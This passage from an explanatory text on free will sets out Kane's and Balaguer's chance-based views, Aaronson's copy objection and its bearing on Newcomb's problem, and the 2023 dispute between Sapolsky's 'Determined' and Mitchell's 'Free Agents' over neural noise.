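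Critics of both philosophers object that the result would be luck. If two identical businesswomen have had exactly the same thoughts, and one stops to help while the other walks on, nothing about either woman explains the difference. Kane replies that each acted on a motive she accepts as her own, and that this is enough to make her responsible. On his blog, Aaronson argued that if a million copies of him each had an equal chance of choosing either of two options, we could be almost certain that about half would choose each one, and he could not see why that would make each copy free. He therefore wants uncertainty that no probability can describe.

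Kane's and Balaguer's views require only ordinary chance, so they conflict with a deterministic decision function but not with a probabilistic one. For a perfectly balanced torn decision, the function outputs 50% for each option. One copy's choice is then no evidence of the other's, and the argument for one-boxing doesn't apply to a player who will remain torn whatever she thinks. But an argument may convince someone who is torn over Newcomb's problem. Her choice is then no longer balanced, and the same argument will probably convince her copy.

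### Sapolsky and Mitchell on noise in the brain

Two scientists revived the dispute over determinism in books published in 2023. In *Determined*, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that nobody has free will, because every act results from earlier biology and circumstances, including the person's hormones that morning, childhood, genes and culture. He challenges his opponents to find a neuron whose activity is unaffected by this history. He doubts that quantum events in the brain can grow large enough to affect behaviour. He says that if they did, they would make people act randomly, which is not what anyone means by free will.

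The geneticist Kevin Mitchell argues in *Free Agents* that physics does not fix what an organism will do, because events at the smallest scale are undetermined. This leaves room for the organism's own structure, shaped by evolution and experience, to influence the result. He also thinks brains use noise. Random variation can help an animal escape a predator. It can also bring new options to a person's mind, and she can then choose among them according to her goals. Sapolsky objects that she did not choose her goals either. Mitchell holds that her history influences her without settling everything she does, and that acting on her own goals is a real form of control, wherever those goals came from.

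Much of this disagreement is about what counts as free will. Sapolsky's view fits a decision function with one output, while Mitchell's fits a function that takes in noise and filters it, so much of the randomness need not affect the final choice. Mitchell's view is compatible with choices having definite probabilities.
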